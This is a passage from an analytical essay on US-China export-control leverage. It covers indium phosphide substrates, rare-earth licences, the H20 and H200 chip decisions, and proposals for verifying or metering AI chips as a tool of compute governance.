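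The often-cited figure of 70 percent is China's share of indium metal. ChinaTechNews' *China has 70% of a material AI needs, IQE’s CEO warns* (2026), for example, cites it alongside a warning about substrate access from the head of IQE, a Welsh company that buys substrates. China's share of finished substrates is only about 10 percent, according to Wang's *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers* (2026).

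That lower figure seems to leave out AXT, a Californian company that makes its substrates in Beijing and needs Chinese permission to export them. Reuters reports that AXT and Japan's Sumitomo Electric together make almost 80 percent of the world's substrates, and that AXT is the second-largest producer. AXT's share must therefore be below 40 percent, which means China can legally block less than half of the world's supply. China's position is much weaker here than in gallium, but it still matters because a new substrate plant takes two to three years to come online, so g is small in the first year.

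AXT's quarterly results show the effect of the licences unusually directly. The table draws on Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026) and the magazine's other reports on the company.

| Quarter | Indium phosphide sales | Order backlog | Export licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $9.1m | n.a. | Not yet required |
| Q1 2025 | $3.8m | n.a. | Required from February |
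| Q2 2025 | $3.6m | under $25m | First one granted in late June |
| Q3 2025 | $13.1m | $49m | Several large orders approved |
| Q4 2025 | $8.0m | over $60m | Fewer than expected |
| Q1 2026 | $13.6m | over $100m | Slightly more than expected |
| Q2 2026 | $30.7m | well over $100m | New batch from late May |
| Q3 2026 | $54.3m | over $500m | Some easing |

The last quarter of 2025 is the best evidence that the controls themselves did harm. Sales fell by 39 percent from the previous quarter while the backlog grew, so weak demand cannot be the reason, and AXT said that MOFCOM had issued fewer permits than it had hoped. Semiconductor Today reported that each permit had been taking about 60 business days, against a nominal limit of 45. North America's share of AXT's total revenue fell from 10 percent to 1 percent within a year. *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export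 permits* (Semiconductor Today, 2026) reports that the share was still 1 percent in early 2026 and links this to the permits. American data centres still received components made from AXT's wafers, however. AXT's customers in Asia and Europe make these components, and the company says several of the largest American cloud operators use its material.

Demand was growing very fast over the same months, which can cause a shortage even without Beijing's export controls. If demand doubles while supply grows by half, a quarter of demand goes unmet.

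Comparing two American makers of optical components helps to separate the effects of China's licence delays from those of demand. Coherent buys mainly from AXT. It warned of a shortage in May 2026, and its chief executive then joined President Trump's trip to China, partly to raise the licence delays. Lumentum buys mainly from Sumitomo and another Japanese producer, JX Advanced Metals, so Chinese licences should have affected it much less. Yet Lumentum was sold out through 2028 despite having quadrupled its output. Sumitomo told Reuters that the controls had not affected its production. Lumentum's shortage must therefore come mostly from demand, though some of AXT's customers may have made it worse by turning to Japanese suppliers.

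Price is less useful for separating the effect of the controls from that of the AI building boom. The average price of a 6-inch wafer rose by 250 percent to $5,000 after the controls began, which implies an earlier price of around $1,400. The boom happened in the same period, and there is no good way to divide the increase between the two.

By the second half of 2026, factory capacity had replaced export licences as the main constraint on indium phosphide supply. China began to approve a new batch of exports in late May, though Han's (2026) *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* reports that suppliers described the relief as limited. AXT then sold almost seven times as much indium phosphide in the third quarter as it had at the end of 2025. Even so, Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reports that it was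 rationing all its customers, including those in China. Buyers in China need no export licence, so AXT could have sold them as much as they wanted if licences had been the bottleneck.

Other reports fit this reading. *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) found a severe shortage in August even though China had recently eased some substrate controls. In early November, *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese summary of analysts' research, put AXT's delivery times at more than nine months and said that permits for its fourth-quarter shipments were largely in place. Supply was still very tight at the end of that month, and *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) attributed the pressure to demand from AI. MOFCOM could slow the licences again at any time, and this would do more damage now than in 2025 because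 nobody has spare supply.

Buyers have responded both by moving away from China and by securing supply from it. LandMark, a Taiwanese optics company, signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo, and Coherent is expanding its own wafer capacity in Texas. But Coherent also paid AXT $25.4 million in advance for wafers, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. Lumentum signed an agreement with AXT that runs to the end of 2031, and AXT is putting its new capacity in Beijing. The material is so scarce that companies seem to prefer a supply the Chinese government might interrupt to no supply at all.

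The licences also favour Chinese manufacturers. A laser maker in China can buy AXT's wafers without waiting for MOFCOM, and China's share of AXT's revenue passed 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese firms make two thirds of the world's optical transceivers, the modules that plug into each end of a link, so much of this material may well leave China inside finished products. Controlling substrates but not transceivers does more to move the profitable middle of the supply chain to China than to deprive American data centres of parts.

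Washington may close this route itself, by blocking imports of new models of Chinese transceivers. AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration plans to do so despite objections from the three companies. American buyers would then depend more on manufacturers outside China, which need either Japanese substrates or a Chinese licence.

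### Whether a mineral monopoly is a hub

Farrell and Newman's exception for commodities such as oil does not obviously apply to gallium, because nearly all of it comes from one country. But gallium is not obviously a hub either. A bank that uses SWIFT benefits when other banks use it too, whereas a company that buys gallium from China gains nothing when others do the same. If a refinery opens in Canada, one customer can switch to it without waiting for the rest, so a mineral monopoly should weaken over time more easily than a payments network.

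In 2025 Farrell and Newman answered this kind of objection by arguing that China's power lies more in processing technology than in the minerals. The case of rare earths fits their argument fairly well. Many countries have the ores, but few firms outside China can separate the heavier elements at scale, and China has restricted exports of the equipment for doing so. The years after 2010 also support the argument, because new mines weakened China's hold much less than their backers had hoped.

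Indium phosphide supports only half of the argument. Power does lie in processing, since China has 70 percent of the indium but buyers worry about wafers. Good crystals are difficult to grow, and component makers must test a new supplier's wafers at length before using them, so switching is slow even when another supplier has wafers to sell. But the leading processors are a Japanese company and an American one, AXT. China has leverage because AXT's factories are there, which gives MOFCOM jurisdiction over technology that a foreign firm developed. American power over the internet rests on jurisdiction in much the same way.

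Processing lacks a network effect. Expertise and customer testing keep buyers from switching suppliers for some years, whereas a network can hold its users for as long as the other users stay. China's materials are therefore better described as temporary chokepoints than as hubs. The chokepoint lasts two or three years at the substrate stage, the time needed for a new plant, and probably longer for heavy rare earths, where competitors would have to develop the skills as well as build the factory.

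## What mutual leverage means for governing AI compute

A country can win concessions with a chokepoint that lasts only two or three years, as China did in 2025 with its control of rare earths. Those negotiations covered chips as well as tariffs, so they matter to anyone who hopes to govern AI through computing power.

### What the two governments exchanged

On April 9, 2025, the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. The same day, it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The H20 has too little computing power to be much use for training large models, but its memory makes it good at inference (running finished models). On April 4, China had begun requiring export licences for seven rare earths. According to Zhang (2025), the resulting delays forced carmakers in the United States,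 Europe and Japan to suspend production.

The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, accused each other of breaking it, and met again in London in June. They did not publish the London terms, but CSIS's *Leverage* inferred that China would resume exports of magnets and some rare earths, and that the United States would keep admitting Chinese students and would probably lift recent limits on aircraft parts and chip design software. In July, Nvidia announced that the White House had promised it licences for the H20.

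The dispute escalated again that autumn with the Affiliates Rule and China's October rare-earth rules. On October 30, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend these new measures for a year. In September 2026 the two sides extended the truce by two months. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was exploring a bigger deal at the time. The dates below come from BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) and Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

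| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended | January 10, 2027 |
| China's rare-earth, battery and superhard-material rules of October 2025 | Suspended | January 10, 2027 |
| China's export bans on 16 American entities, and its Unreliable Entity List measures against 11 others | Suspended | January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended | January 27, 2027 |
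| China's ban on dual-use goods for the American military | In force | n.a. |
| China's licences for gallium, germanium, antimony, indium and seven rare earths | In force | n.a. |
| US controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | In force | n.a. |

Although the ban is suspended, exporters must still apply to MOFCOM to sell dual-use goods to the 16 U.S. entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry therefore continues to learn who buys what.

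Trump rated the Busan summit "12 out of 10". Zhang thinks he misread the outcome, because China had paused a threat that was mostly not yet in effect and kept the April licences, which were doing the damage. But the United States did much the same, suspending a six-week-old rule on subsidiaries while keeping its main controls on AI chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over those controls were still unresolved when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November 2026.

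### Why Washington let Nvidia sell the H20

In June, Bessent assured senators that Washington was not trading chips for rare earths, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later suggested that it had reversed the H20 ban in return for rare-earth magnets. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, which reports both statements, adds that officials did not claim until July that they had always meant the ban as a bargaining chip. Officials who have just made a concession have an obvious reason to say this. Rhodium still sees the reversal as an implicit admission that China's pressure worked.

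Nvidia's lobbying is another possible cause. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, met Trump on July 10, four days before the company announced the reversal. The meeting alone proves only that Huang had access to Trump, but officials then defended the decision with Nvidia's argument that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack".

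The Biden administration limited the performance of chips that could be sold to China and tightened those limits over time. Trump officials replied that a fixed limit gives Huawei the Chinese market once its chips reach that limit, so the United States should sell better chips as China's own improve. Rhodium Group criticizes this "sliding scale" for giving Beijing another reason to fund Huawei's progress, since each advance would lead Washington to relax its controls.

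Later events involving the stronger H200 chip help distinguish between the explanations. Washington agreed to H200 sales in late 2025, after Busan. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes an arrangement brokered by Huang and Trump that routed the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

China then limited its own firms' purchases. In *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, Li (2026) reported in July 2026 that H200 deliveries were negligible even though more buyers had American licences. That month Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information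 says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the purchases would temporarily ease a shortage of training capacity while China still aimed for self-sufficiency.

The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the third quarter. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the company said in November that it had stopped shipping them.

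Lobbying and the belief in dependence explain the H200 decision better than Chinese pressure does, because a government would be unlikely to use its rare-earth leverage to get chips that it then turned away. The H20 decision is harder to explain. Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred the chip's installation, which suggests that Beijing did not badly want it, but Beijing may have wanted Washington to set a precedent by lifting a chip restriction. Pressure over magnets probably made Washington willing to concede something, and Nvidia probably influenced what Washington conceded. The decision on design software is easier to explain, since Washington restricted the software during the dispute and eased the restriction once it had a deal.

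The H200 case is also evidence against the belief that China will stay dependent on Nvidia. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing puts creating a market for Chinese chipmakers ahead of access to Nvidia's better hardware.

### Whose leverage lasts longer

How much either government can get for its controls in the next negotiation depends partly on how long those controls keep working. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) compares the two sides' chokepoints on durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability, and thinks the American one is stronger on all five.

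Camba argues that a rare-earth ban does most of its harm at the start, because high prices soon draw governments and investors into mining and refining. Chip controls keep working because they stop Chinese firms from learning through contact with foreign technology, as Huawei once did in telecoms. China's rare earths are also easier to replace, since ores and separation methods exist elsewhere, whereas American and allied firms make about 90 percent of chipmaking equipment. Smuggling does not make up the shortfall. Camba cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, accounting for between 6 and 10 percent of the country's AI computing capacity.

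On feedback, Camba argues that each Chinese restriction on rare-earth exports leads to more funding for China's future competitors, while sales of each generation of American chips fund the next. On sustainability, the cost of cleaning up pollution is eroding the price advantage of China's refiners, while American chip firms can draw on deep capital markets.

The claim about precision is the least convincing. Camba thinks a rare-earth ban is blunt and also hurts Chinese magnet makers, because traders hoard material and domestic prices rise. But an export ban leaves more material in China, so any price rise should be brief. MOFCOM can also be precise by licensing exports instead of banning them, as it was when its indium phosphide licences favoured laser makers in China.

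The reaction to export controls also works against the United States. Rhodium Group thinks the U.S. chip controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance, and Camba expects China's controls to provoke the same reaction abroad.

Zhang argues that China's chokepoints are the durable ones. A mine-to-magnet supply chain takes 10 to 15 years to build, while chips soon become obsolete and China already has "good enough" substitutes. China also has clay deposits that yield heavy rare earths cheaply, tens of thousands of engineers who know how to separate them, and a home market that uses about 70 percent of the world's supply. A new Western processing plant would cost three to four times as much as a Chinese one.

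But Zhang also describes serious Chinese weaknesses. About half of China's heavy rare-earth inputs come from parts of Myanmar that armed groups control. China's best magnet factories license Japanese patents and use German and Japanese furnaces, so a full Chinese embargo could provoke a damaging counter-embargo. Zhang thinks this is why Beijing settled for a pause at Busan.

Zhang's argument about obsolescence is doubtful. Individual chips go out of date, but American controls also cover each new generation, so the argument depends on whether Chinese chipmakers are catching up. Their chips may be "good enough" for inference but less so for training. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

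Camba and Zhang disagree more about who is winning than about timing. Camba expects new plants to reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s if they open on schedule, but concedes that dysprosium and terbium will take longer. Zhang also expects Western plants to open in the 2030s. On either forecast, China would still have this leverage in any AI negotiation held in the next few years.

### Whether counter-chokepoints weaken compute governance

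The argument that mutual leverage affects compute governance has three premises: compute governance relies on denying chips to someone, the target can now withhold supplies in return, and governments will therefore trade their chip limits for other things they want.

Compute governance relies on denying access to chips when it aims to hold back a rival state, but mostly not when it regulates domestic developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Belfield, who describes the American export controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places extra safety duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This doesn't require denying anyone chips, though regulators have to rely on figures the developers report themselves.

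The Affiliates Rule is the best evidence that China can retaliate in kind when the United States denies it technology. Even Camba accepts that Beijing got the rule suspended by threatening American industry. Fear of retaliation may also have delayed American enforcement. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested in November 2026 that Lutnick might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations. Trump was commenting on a quarrel between two cabinet members, so the remark is weak evidence of what Lutnick was thinking.

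The United States has nevertheless tightened its controls during the truce. A rule announced on November 16, 2026 restricts Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop firms from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

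The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

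MOFCOM threatened countermeasures the next day, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported, but a week later the ministry extended the suspension of its gallium ban. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs could still strain the truce. China's ability to retaliate has therefore made chip controls riskier for Washington without preventing new ones.

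The last premise, that limits become tradeable, is true of only some controls. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, such as those on chipmaking equipment, which are meant to hold back Chinese chip production, from "transactional" ones used for bargaining, such as the limits on design software. Washington has so far traded transactional controls and kept the foundational ones. But officials can change the stated purpose of a control, as they did with the H20.

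Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that the American controls depend on help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, and that frequent policy changes in Washington make it hard for those governments and their industries to plan. An ally also has less reason to give up sales for a security rule that the United States might trade away for magnets.

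### Chips as leverage for an AI agreement

The United States could help AI governance by giving up limits on chip exports in exchange for limits on AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most members of that treaty renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Similarly, a country could gain access to advanced chips by accepting limits on how it uses them.

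Chatham House doubts that chips are valuable enough for this kind of bargain, because smugglers already supply some of them, firms such as DeepSeek have learned to build strong models with less computing power, and the benefits of AI increasingly depend on how widely a society uses it. The efficiency argument is weaker than it looks, since a better algorithm also helps a developer with more chips, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese firms' computing resources. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases are better evidence for Chatham House's conclusion, because permission to buy chips is worth little to a government that restricts those purchases itself. Chipmaking tools would probably be worth more to China, but Washington has kept controls on them out of the bargaining.

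The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reported in September that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and Bessent had also discussed a communications channel for serious AI incidents. These talks run alongside the trade truce, so they provide little evidence of whether access to chips could secure a Chinese commitment on AI.

Another hope is that mutual vulnerability would help enforce an agreement, since each side could quickly punish the other for breaking it. Zhang describes Busan as "a mutual recognition of reciprocal dependencies", which suggests that such threats can at least produce a pause. *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that neither government has built the "mutual assurances" that could prevent new hostilities and that both are preparing to win the next round. Threats also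 deter cheating only if the other side can detect it, and a foreign government cannot observe a training run the way customs officers can count magnets at a border.

### Checking chips instead of denying them

Verification could supply some of that missing information. Chatham House recommends supplementing export controls with limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on large-scale use of finished models, and identity checks on cloud customers. The remote-access rule is a step towards identity checks because it requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. This gives the United States some of the panopticon effect that its chip controls have lacked. The rule adds up a customer's use across linked data centres, but the customer could still divide its work among unrelated providers.

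The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to verify that their AI chips stay where the buyer is authorised to use them, through built-in tracking or regular on-site audits. In one tracking method, a trusted server sends a message that only the chip can answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. Rhodium Group reported in July 2025 that support was moving towards audits, which the White House adviser David Sacks preferred. Both approaches would make it easier to enforce a policy of denying chips to certain buyers, but would not replace that policy.

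On-chip metering depends less on denying countries chips, because a meter counts the operations a chip performs, so a country could keep its chips and prove that it had stayed within an agreed limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip to track a usage allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and a determined government could probably tamper with them.

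No working prototype of a secure meter exists. According to the same paper, leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop one, and it would take another four years for enough metered chips to come into use. Even if the work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, metering would not be widespread before late 2031. Chip production may be less concentrated by then, according to the paper, which would make it harder to put the same meter into most of the world's chips.

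Metering would also require China to use chips that contain the meters. Nvidia and TSMC could build them into their products, but Beijing is steering Chinese companies towards Huawei's. The Straits Times reported that cybersecurity was one of the concerns behind Beijing's limits on the H200, and a chip that reports its activity to foreigners would do little to ease that concern. If the United States sells China fewer chips, or China refuses to buy them, more Chinese AI will run on hardware that outsiders can check only with China's consent.
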